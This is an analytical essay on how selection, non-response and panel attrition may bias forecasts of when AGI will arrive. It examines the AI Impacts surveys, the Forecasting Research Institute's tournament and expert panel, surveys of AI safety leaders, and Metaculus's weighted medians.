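People in AI safety give the earliest dates. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) gave a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Even the latest answer, 2045, was five years earlier than the date the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave that spring, on the condition that AGI arrives this century. The definitions differ, but the summit's seems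 no easier to meet. It required AI to be able to do more than 90% of all jobs, including manual ones, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

The summit's organisers warned that their respondents were a self-selected group, and the commenter titotal argued that this also affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. According to titotal, people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and those who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend such a summit. Another commenter complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their views and then sent them widely read memos before polling them. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before they read the memos.

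Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.86, industry staff 2.93 and academics 3.18. This fits the idea that safety work attracts people with short timelines, but the answers depend on people's attitudes as well as the dates they expect. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 could disagree with the statement because they think that is soon enough to worry about. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, and just 10% of the people Field emailed responded.

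The closest evidence on company staff comes from 25 interviews in August and September 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. The academics were more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth in its own abilities. The interviewers had invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and others through their own contacts, so even the academics they interviewed were probably more interested in the idea than most of the profession.

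Company leaders have warned that superintelligence is imminent, but the vast majority of the forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) are for much slower progress.

Similar gaps appear among people who specialise in forecasting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. 80,000 Hours compares the 2022 tournament's superforecasters with Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters with much more interest in AI. The superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while Samotsvety in 2023 gave about 28% by 2030. Both groups had strong records on other questions, so forecasting skill is unlikely to explain the gap.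 But the gap may partly reflect timing, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's own dates had moved considerably earlier since 2022.

### Who stays, and who was never there

Selection can continue after people join a field. Suppose 100 people start work on AI safety, half with short timelines and half with long ones. Each year, 5% of those with short timelines leave, compared with 15% of those with long timelines, for whom the work feels less urgent. After ten years, about 30 people with short timelines and 10 with long ones remain. The share with short timelines has risen from half to three-quarters, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new about AI.

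Arguments can accumulate unevenly too. Writing about AI risk, the forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments about AGI, while no community has put the same effort into the opposite case. When a newcomer compares the two sides, the difference partly reflects how much time people have spent on each. One objection is that academia rewards papers that expose the limits of current AI systems, and many researchers write them without belonging to any sceptical movement.

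Selection also affects sceptics, because a researcher who finds AGI implausible may choose another branch of AI, where most colleagues agree, or leave AI altogether. In the student example, those who stayed out of AGI research were also wrong, by five years in the other direction. Social caution can push dates later still, because "not in my lifetime" sounds more sober than "2030", which can make a professor sound like a crank. Anonymous surveys should reduce that pressure, but they can't undo its influence on what people read and take seriously. Nobody has measured whether these pressures are stronger than those that favour early dates.

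The remaining reply is that people who study AGI know more about it. Field found that 63% of his respondents had never heard of, or had only heard of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about AI. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so neither group was better informed on everything.

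Researchers could separate selection from learning by asking students when they expect AGI to arrive, before they choose a speciality, and asking them again some years later. If the students who went on to work on AGI had already given earlier dates than their peers, that part of the gap would be due to selection. If their dates became earlier only after they joined the field, they might have learned something or come to agree with their colleagues.

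## Does non-response distort the surveys of AI researchers?

Career choice affects who is invited to a survey, and non-response can add a second bias. The AI Impacts surveys are well suited to studying this second bias because the project writes to named authors instead of waiting for volunteers, and can look up those who don't reply. By contrast, the non-profit Palisade Research used its own contacts to recruit current and former staff of AI companies for a 2026 series of video interviews, and mostly those with something to say agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

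The table shows the four AI Impacts surveys, with figures from Sandkühler and colleagues, AI Impacts and Portfolio. Each date is when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | about 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

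The 10% response rate for 2024 is approximate because some invitations reached the wrong people. The organisers removed those people's replies, which reduced the total from 2,052 to 1,580. About 10% of the intended authors replied if the wrong recipients were equally likely to reply. If most of the wrong recipients ignored the email, the authors' rate was higher, and it can't have been lower than about 8%.

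Such rates are ordinary for large email surveys. AI Impacts cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys. Their median response rate was 26%, but the analysis implies a rate of around 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues used similar recruitment methods for a 2025 survey of AI researchers and got a 4% response rate.

### Where the 2023 survey lost people

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked for the email address of everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. It wrote to about 20,000 people, but the published response rate of 15% implies that it counted only about 18,500 of them, presumably those whose addresses worked. It sent people an advance notice, an invitation that gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", an offer of $50, and many reminders.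 In the 2022 survey, reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8–9% after the first emails to about 17%.

The 2,778 respondents include everyone who answered at least one question, but about 95% of them reached the last page. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The most skipped question asked how many years it would be until machines could do the job of an AI researcher, and one in ten people skipped it. If everyone who skipped it would have given a later date than the median respondent, the true median would be at about the 56th percentile of the recorded answers instead of the 50th.

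Nearly all the people missing from the survey therefore answered no questions. AI Impacts reports that only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, which is roughly 490 people, or 3% of the non-respondents. The other 97% never saw the questions. They ignored the email, decided not to take part after reading it, or never received it.

### Reweighting the groups that answered less

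AI Impacts looked up what it could about many non-respondents and compared them with the respondents. Most groups responded at similar rates. The exceptions included women, who were 66% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people who took their first degree in Asia, who were 84% as likely.

The second difference affects the date. In a preprint of the 2023 results, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The resulting error in the mean is easy to estimate:

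change in the mean = (group's share of invitees − its share of respondents) × gap in dates

If 30% of the invited authors took their first degree in Asia, they would make up 0.30 × 0.84 = 25.2% of the respondents. Restoring their full weight would move the mean by 0.048 × (−11) years, or about half a year earlier. If they made up 50% of the invitees, the mean would move about 11 months earlier. These figures are only a guide, because the published date isn't a mean. The calculation also assumes that the response rate and the 11-year gap describe the same people. It would be less reliable if the response rate were for people who live in Asia, since many researchers study there and work elsewhere.

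Women make up only about a tenth of the invited authors, so their lower response rate matters even less. If women's forecasts differed from men's by ten years, correcting for the imbalance in responses would move the mean forecast by about four months.

Researchers at the leading AI companies probably have too little weight in the 2024 survey, but the effect is harder to assess because many of them were never on the list. If they are 5% of the field but 1% of the respondents, and expect HLMI 12 years before everyone else, giving them their full weight would again move the mean about half a year earlier. The 2023 edition provides a small check on the list because it added four venues to the two that AI Impacts had used before. Researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the old ones, although a researcher whose employer has stopped publishing wouldn't be at any of the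 six.

These corrections are small, and like all weighting they can't remove bias within each category, such as a greater willingness to answer among people who expect HLMI early. Men were about 1.6 times as likely as women to answer the 2023 survey, which gives a rough idea of how much a trait can affect willingness to respond. Suppose half the researchers in a field expect HLMI in 2030 and half in 2070, and the early group is 1.6 times as likely to respond. The early group would make up about 61% of respondents, and the respondents' mean date would be between four and five years earlier than the whole field's. If the late group were more likely to respond by the same ratio, the mean would be too late by the same amount. Nobody has measured the true ratio for opinions about dates.

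### The criticism and Grace's reply

The public argument about non-response has mostly concerned the danger of AI. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, summarized the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A reader called lilly commented that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, and that those researchers may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* brought criticism of the survey's risk figures to a wider readership.

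Grace replied in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025. She argued that the survey's questions about extinction could hardly have deterred unconcerned researchers, since the invitation didn't mention risk and few people left after seeing the questions. She accepted that AI safety researchers are probably keener to take part, but said there are too few to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats that as a rough upper limit on the safety community's share of respondents.

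Her best evidence comes from people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little. They gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of it, so the enthusiasts can't be responsible for the 5% median.

This is a good answer to the claim that worried researchers produced the risk figure. It is a weaker defence of the sample in general, partly because so many people answer exactly 5%. Grace calculates that the 45th and 50th percentiles of the answers are both 5%, so the sample can change somewhat without moving the median. The combined forecast for HLMI is a smooth curve, so even a small change in who answers would move its 50% date a little.

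### Does the reply cover dates?

The invitation hid the questions about risk, but it revealed that the survey was about the future of AI progress. It also linked to earlier surveys. Grace argues that recipients wouldn't have expected questions about extinction, since the abstract of one of those surveys is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. But that abstract also gave researchers who consider such forecasts worthless enough information to delete the email. The wording therefore protects the risk figures from non-response bias much better than it protects the dates.

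The argument about the small number of enthusiasts applies more easily here. Suppose the 10.3% who had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines expect HLMI 20 years earlier than the other respondents. If they were twice as likely to respond, their true share of the field is about 5.4%, and their overrepresentation made the mean forecast about one year too early. Even if they were almost absent from the wider field, the error would be only about two years. But this applies only to people with a long-standing interest in social impacts. An engineer who is excited by recent progress but has never thought about its consequences could also be keener to answer, and would be among the other 89.7%.

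Grace also reports that changing the organisations named in the 2022 invitation made no systematic difference to response rates. She tried several combinations of Oxford University, its Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, AI Impacts and no affiliation. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, since she sent small batches in sequence and also changed other parts of the email. Equal response rates also don't show that the same kinds of people replied. If MIRI's name attracted ten extra people who expect AI soon and put off ten who don't, the survey's forecast would shift earlier even though the response rate stayed the same.

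In the online forum thread *2022 ai expert survey results*, one commenter suggested finding out which characteristics predict who responds, then checking whether they also predict the answers, and said Baobao Zhang and Noemi Dreksler had done some of this for a 2019 survey. Another maintained that there was no good way to determine the bias from MIRI's logo in particular. Both have a point, because researchers can look up a non-respondent's citations or country but not their opinions.

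The 2024 edition provides a little direct evidence about people who refuse. AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain their decision, and 12 did. Two wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research. One objected to its use in campaigns to slow AI down, the other to long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace thinks this suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks even that is unlikely and that the effect would be small.

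Her estimate implies a modest error in the survey's dates. With a response rate of 10%, a tenth of the non-respondents is 9% of everyone invited. If those people would have given dates 20 years later than everyone else, the survey's mean is 1.8 years too early. But the estimate depends on very few people. Even if the 12 were a random sample of non-respondents, two out of 12 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and at 48% the error would be almost nine years. The two objectors might also have moved the mean in opposite directions, since someone who opposes slowing AI down may expect it to arrive soon.

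The respondents' views of their colleagues are weak evidence that outliers don't dominate the sample. The 2023 survey asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. 10% said "a lot", 46% "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". If the sample were full of unusual enthusiasts, more of them might have said "a lot", unless they wrongly assumed that most of their colleagues agreed with them. Müller and Bostrom pursued non-respondents directly but got only three answers, which don't settle the question either.

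Grace acknowledges that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see what difference it makes. AI Impacts has already varied the payment to learn how to get more replies, but to detect bias it would have to assign the payments at random. Offering $200 to 1,500 randomly chosen authors would cost about $75,000 if a quarter of them answered. The project spends roughly $100,000 on payments for a whole survey. The Norwegian experiment is a reason for caution, though, because the people there who answered for the money differed from those who never answered.

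### Could falling response explain the earlier dates?

Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the response rate fell by about a third and the forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier. Perhaps sceptics had grown tired of answering. If opinions hadn't changed and losing one respondent in three caused the whole shift, the people who dropped out would have had to expect HLMI 15 years later, on average, than those who kept answering. A gap that size is possible, though larger than the 11-year gap associated with place of study. Losing sceptics could more easily explain one or two of the five years.

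The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is much harder to explain by a falling response rate. The rate fell only from about 17% to 15%, so to account for the shift, the lost respondents would have had to expect HLMI more than a century later than the rest. The mix of respondents could still have changed while the rate stayed about the same, because ChatGPT launched between the two surveys and may have made enthusiasts more likely to respond and tired sceptics less likely to.

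Answers to the survey's other questions are evidence against a general influx of enthusiasts. Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, that appeared in both years. On average, the forecast dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. People who are optimistic about AI in general should have given earlier dates for most of these tasks too. The two groups of respondents could still have differed in their views on HLMI alone, but a real change of mind among researchers is the simpler explanation for most of the 13-year shift.

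### Framing effects are larger

The 2023 survey also measured how much the forecast dates depend on how the question is asked. A randomly chosen half of the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI.

The first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in about 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in about 2057. Sandkühler and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047 for HLMI. That date would have been seven years earlier if the survey had used only the first format, and ten years later if it had used only the second.

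The gap between HLMI in 2047 and the automation of all occupations in 2116 is four times as large. Non-response can't have caused it, because respondents were assigned to the questions at random. Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and a request to name one of the last occupations that machines would be able to take over, which may have drawn attention to the hardest cases. Some people may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. Some may have answered when businesses would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when the machines could exist.

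A third method gave a result close to the HLMI date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with the combined forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for all occupations. The 93-year forecast (2116) therefore looks like an outlier, but the extrapolation covers one area of AI at a time and assumes a constant rate of progress, whereas most respondents said progress had sped up.

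Non-response would have to be extreme to match even the smaller of these framing effects. In the field where half the researchers expect HLMI in 2030 and half in 2070, the early group would have to be about 12 times as likely to respond as the late group to make the mean 17 years too early. If they were twice as likely, the mean would be about seven years too early. Non-response could not produce an error as large as the 69-year framing effect in this field, because its forecasts span only 40 years.

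## Who sits on recruited panels, and does it change the dates?

AI Impacts can offer money and send reminders, but it cannot make researchers respond to its emails. The organisers of a recruited panel have more control, because they choose the professions and pay members to come back. But a panel still contains only people who agreed to join, and members can drop out at each new survey. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked two such groups about AI, one in a 2022 tournament and the other on a monthly panel since 2025.

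### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who between them answered 172 questions. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the same total of 169 people but lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The tournament lasted four months and had four stages.

After months of discussion, the two groups still disagreed almost as much as before. One likely reason is the number of questions. Anyone who tried to discuss all 172 would have had to cover about ten a week, which leaves little time to find out why someone else disagrees. Also, hardly anything that happens in four months can show whether a forecast for 2050 or 2100 is right. The groups had qualified differently too, the experts through careers in their subjects and the superforecasters through accurate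 forecasts about politics. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who worked on the tournament, says the aim was to make each side's starting beliefs clear, and adds that "they might both be wrong".

Murphy and colleagues describe a follow-up comparison of forecasts made in 2022. A small sample of experts expected faster AI progress than about 80 superforecasters did, but both groups underestimated it. The superforecasters' median AGI forecast (a 25% chance by 2048) came from only 33 people, or 37% of the superforecasters in the tournament. If interest in AI affected which of them answered, there was a selection effect even within this carefully chosen group.

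### Who joined the expert panel

The institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and published the first results that November. Murphy and colleagues wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult, so they made separate lists for four professions. For computer science, they listed highly cited researchers of various ages and people who had written top-rated papers at leading AI conferences. The economists had written influential papers on AI and technology, attended conferences on the economics of AI, or belonged to a standing panel of American economists. For industry, they listed contributors to leading models and staff of heavily funded AI companies, and for policy, research staff at think tanks and similar institutions. They also invited people from Time magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI.

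The organizers extended the lists when too few people joined. Invited experts could also recommend others, which added 172 names. Recommendations may bring in people who think like those already included, and the entry rules for recommended experts excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

The table shows how many people on each extended list took part. The shares are calculated from the published counts.

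| Group | People on the list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% |

The four professions together had 280 participants out of 4,013, or 7%. In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, so the true share may be slightly higher, but it is no better than the response rate of the AI Impacts surveys. Careful recruitment therefore hasn't removed the risk of a large non-response bias among the experts. The risk is much lower for the superforecasters because nearly everyone invited agreed to take part, though how people become superforecasters is a separate kind of selection. The institute also recruited about 1,400 members of the public, mostly people who had worked hard on its earlier studies.

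Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, so experts earn up to about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56. Accurate forecasts and good written explanations can also win prizes. This pay probably matters more to a think-tank researcher than to an engineer at a leading AI company, which may be one reason for the low share of experts from industry.

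### Two imbalances that pull in opposite directions

Murphy and colleagues also compared the people who joined with those they had originally set out to recruit. The respondents were slightly younger (37 on average, compared with 40) and slightly less experienced (12 years, compared with 14). The top-cited computer scientists among them averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited. Two other differences were much larger.

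People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they will do the most good, made up 14% of the invitees but 28% of the respondents. The definition was deliberately broad, covering anyone who endorsed the movement, described themselves as close to it, had funding ties to it, or worked on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. The other large difference was among staff of the top AI companies, who made up 18% of the invitees but 8% of the respondents. If the people on the extended lists had the same mix as the original invitees, those with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, and company staff were about 40% as likely.

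Company staff and people with ties to effective altruism plausibly both expect AGI earlier than other experts do. If so, having too few of the former and too many of the latter causes errors that partly cancel. If each group's dates are ten years earlier than everyone else's, the excess of people with ties to effective altruism makes the mean 1.4 years too early (0.14 × 10), and the shortage of company staff makes it one year too late (0.10 × 10). The mean is then about five months too early, ignoring people who belong to both groups. If the gap is 20 years for people with ties to effective altruism and five for company staff, the mean is 2.3 years too early.

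Murphy and colleagues correct the imbalances by raking. They adjust the weight of each person's answers so that the panel matches the invitation list on one trait, then on the next, and repeat the cycle until it roughly matches on all of them. The traits include age, experience, gender, education, continent, ties to effective altruism and work at a top AI company. They also give the four professions equal weight. In the first wave, the weighting reduced the share of effective altruists from 28% to 12% and raised the share of staff at top AI companies from 8% to 16%.

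The weighting made no substantial difference to the results of the first three waves. That is reassuring about ties to effective altruism, the imbalance that critics might worry about most. However, those waves didn't ask when AGI will arrive, and forecasts of that date may depend more on such ties than forecasts of electricity use do. The weighted results also rely on fewer than 30 people from top AI companies, each counted about twice as much as before. This helps only if their views are similar to those of the colleagues who declined.

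### Which groups differ

Profession made little difference to the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on 68 forecasts about AI progress, for a total of 408 comparisons. They found statistically significant differences in 32, and chance alone would produce about 20. This result goes against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are enthusiastic.

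The groups are small, though, so a comparison of 68 economists with 76 computer scientists would reliably detect only a gap of at least about half a standard deviation. If experts' AGI dates had a standard deviation of 20 years, the comparison might easily miss a difference of nearly a decade between the two professions. The industry comparison also can't show whether people who build the most advanced models expect faster progress, because only 20 of the industry group's 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

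The experts disagreed mostly with others in their own profession. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Across the questions that let people express their uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Balancing the professions therefore does little to protect the panel from selection effects, because the economists who joined may still differ from those who declined.

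Experts differed more clearly from the other two groups. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in 26% and more in 4%, with no clear difference in the rest. For example, the median expert thought that driverless vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters. But superforecasters gave the highest forecast for the share of newly approved drug sales that would come from AI-discovered drugs by 2040, at 45%, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public.

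### The same question on two panels

A second study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), surveyed economists, AI company staff, think-tank researchers, superforecasters and the public, so their forecasts can be compared. But comparing groups within one panel can't show what would have happened if the organisers had recruited different economists or company staff.

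The researchers documented their recruitment in enough detail for others to check. Economists needed a doctorate, a job with an organisation based in an OECD country, and either a minimum number of citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions. To find economists who study AI, the researchers searched a database of economics papers and ranked authors by citations, adjusted for the age of each paper. They invited the top ten and then two out of every three people down to rank 300. They added 481 names from events on the economics of AI and 636 from leading institutions, before removing duplicates. For industry, they drew names at random within each company, with 454 from developers of leading language models and 1,755 from well-funded AI firms. They also report that a clerical error led them to pick 65 people from one company instead of 50.

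The final sample included 27 industry staff, about 1.2% of the 2,209 names drawn (a slight underestimate, because some names appeared twice), and 24 policy researchers, about 4% of the 594 invited. The target was 50 for each group. When a tenth or fewer of the people invited from a think tank responded, the organizers invited more of its staff. This raises the number of participants but doesn't show why the others declined.

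In February 2026 the institute gave its monthly panel a shorter version of the same survey. Both groups estimated the probability that AI progress by 2030 would best fit a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Monthly panel | Economic-effects study |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 10% |
| Industry and policy experts | 23% | 15% |
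| Superforecasters | 15% | 10% |
| General public | 20% | 19% |

The economists on the monthly panel thought rapid progress twice as likely as the economists in the economic-effects study did. Both groups are economists, so a different mix of professions can't explain the gap. Timing might explain it, because the economic-effects study collected answers from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, while the panel answered between 9 February and 2 March, after more AI news had come out. But the public's answers were almost the same in both surveys, so the news would have had to change experts' views without changing the public's.

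Selection plausibly explains at least part of the gap. Joining the monthly panel means committing to a year or more of regular work on AI forecasts, and economists who think AI will change little have less reason to join. Being on the panel may also have changed its economists' views, because they had spent months answering questions about AI and reading about its progress. Separating the two effects would require data on the panelists' opinions from before they joined.

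When the economists assumed that the rapid scenario would happen, the two groups gave similar economic forecasts. Those on the panel expected annual growth of 3.0% in 2030, and those in the other study expected 3.3%. Recruitment seems to have had less effect on these forecasts than on how likely the economists thought rapid progress was, and an AI timeline depends directly on that judgment.

### An AGI date that depends on the panel

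In the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Both dates assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert and the median superforecaster each thought 80% likely. The superforecasters' slightly earlier date is a change from 2022 and 2025, when they generally expected less progress than the experts.

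It is somewhat unclear what these dates mean because the Forecasting Research Institute's definition is inconsistent. The main text says that AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote says that it must outperform "the top human performance" on most non-physical work. Panelists who had the footnote's test in mind would presumably have given later dates.

Letting the panel decide whether AGI exists avoids a long argument about tests, but it makes the outcome depend on who is still a member. Suppose 45 of 100 panelists would agree in 2045 that AGI exists, and the other 55 only in 2050. The panel would then reach a majority in 2050. But if 12 of those 55 had resigned before 2045, the 45 would be a majority of the remaining 88, and the official date would be five years earlier with the same AI systems. Forecasters who take the question literally therefore have to predict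 which of their colleagues will stay on the panel.

The institute's first report had already misdescribed a survey result, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal, who had also criticised the survey of AI safety leaders, pointed out that the institute had instead asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Someone certain that 23% would choose it and someone who thought 23% was only the most likely result would both answer 23%, and neither answer gives the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording. The mistake was in the framing, not the selection of panelists, since a perfectly representative panel would have produced the same misleading sentence.

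### Changed minds or a changed panel?

The AGI question was new in the eighth wave, so there is no earlier date for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth wave, which was about serious harm from AI. The institute planned to turn to AI's benefits after that. For now, the best evidence of whether panel members change their minds is the question the panel has answered twice, on AI's impact on society by 2040.

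The number of experts who completed the panel's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third, when losses were largest among policy researchers (7.2%) and smallest among economists (1.7%). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. By February 2026, 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public were answering. Superforecasters have been the most likely to keep responding, although they earn half as much as the experts and spend twice as long on each survey.

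The rises of 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters cover only the 264 people who completed both the first and eighth waves, so these departures didn't cause them. The experts' average ended at about 8, the level of a technology of the century (such as electricity), and the share of experts who thought that level most likely rose from 38% to 53%. While 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point, 11% lowered theirs by as much.

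The people who left could still have changed their forecasts differently from those who stayed. At most 399 experts and superforecasters took part in the first wave, so the 264 are at least 66% of that group. If a third of the original experts left, they would have had to lower their forecasts by an average of 0.4 points to offset the 0.2-point rise among the rest. That is possible if people left because AI had disappointed them, but it seems unlikely in a period when the remaining experts, the superforecasters and the public all raised their forecasts.

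Members may also have influenced one another, because the institute publishes the results and they can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. Over the nine months, the gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 points to 0.17, far more than the tournament's months of discussion would have suggested. New AI systems could have convinced both groups, or the superforecasters could have moved towards the experts after seeing their answers. The public's average rose by only 0.07 points, from 7.18 to 7.25, so answering repeated surveys about AI doesn't by itself seem to raise people's expectations much.

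## Do open platforms and markets correct for who takes part?

The organisers of a panel know whom they invited, so they can count how many declined. An open platform has no invitation list and therefore no response rate. Platforms could still compensate for this by giving more weight to recent forecasts, and markets by paying people who notice a wrong price and trade against it.

### Who forecasts on Metaculus

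Metaculus describes its forecasters as "often inspired by altruistic causes" and names AI and effective altruism among its main subjects. One of its two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of technologies such as AI. This background fits 80,000 Hours' suspicion that the site's AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI, but it doesn't show whether they would give earlier or later dates than other people would. The question pages show the number of forecasters but not their jobs.

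Forecasters also influence each other. Metaculus hides the combined forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few answers don't sway everyone else. After that, users see it unless they hide it in their settings. They can also read each other's reasoning in the comments, which Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* presents as a way for forecasters to learn from each other. This may well make individuals more accurate, but it also makes their errors more alike, so averaging removes less of the error. Automated forecasters don't add to the problem directly, because Metaculus leaves bots out of the combined forecast by default.

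Metaculus's combined forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It counts only each person's latest forecast, and Metaculus has used weights proportional to e^√n, where n is the forecast's position from oldest to newest. On a question with 1,741 forecasters, the newest 100 forecasts would then carry about 71% of the weight. This keeps the figure up to date, but it adds a selection effect, because people who care a lot about AGI probably update their forecasts more often than others.

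### What moved the Metaculus dates

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The easier one, by Anthony (2020), covers "weakly general" AI and has no robotics test. The harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is the source of the AGI dates quoted so far. The table traces forecasts for the harder question.

| Date of the forecast | Median date for general AI | Forecasters |
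|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 1,499 |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 1,741 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | about 1,800 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | about 1,800 |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | about 1,900 |

The March figure comes from a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, and the July figure comes from Metaculus' own list of AGI questions. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a median of 2 May 2027 in July 2025, from 1,663 forecasters. A year later, the list gave a median of 23 August 2028, from about 1,800.

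The forecast date for the harder question moved later by 27 months between February and August 2025. Its forecasters may have changed their minds, but at least 242 people also joined in those months. Counted equally, the newcomers would be 14% of the August total. If nobody else had revised a forecast, the e^√n weights would have given the newcomers about 95% of the influence, enough to move the date almost anywhere. If many long-standing users had revised their forecasts after the newcomers arrived, the newcomers would have had little influence. The published median is compatible with either explanation.

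Metaculus' guide gives an example of a combined forecast that changes even though no forecaster changes their mind. Alex gives an event 80% and Bailey gives it 60%, so the combined forecast is 70%. Cedar then joins with 20%, which lowers it to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%.

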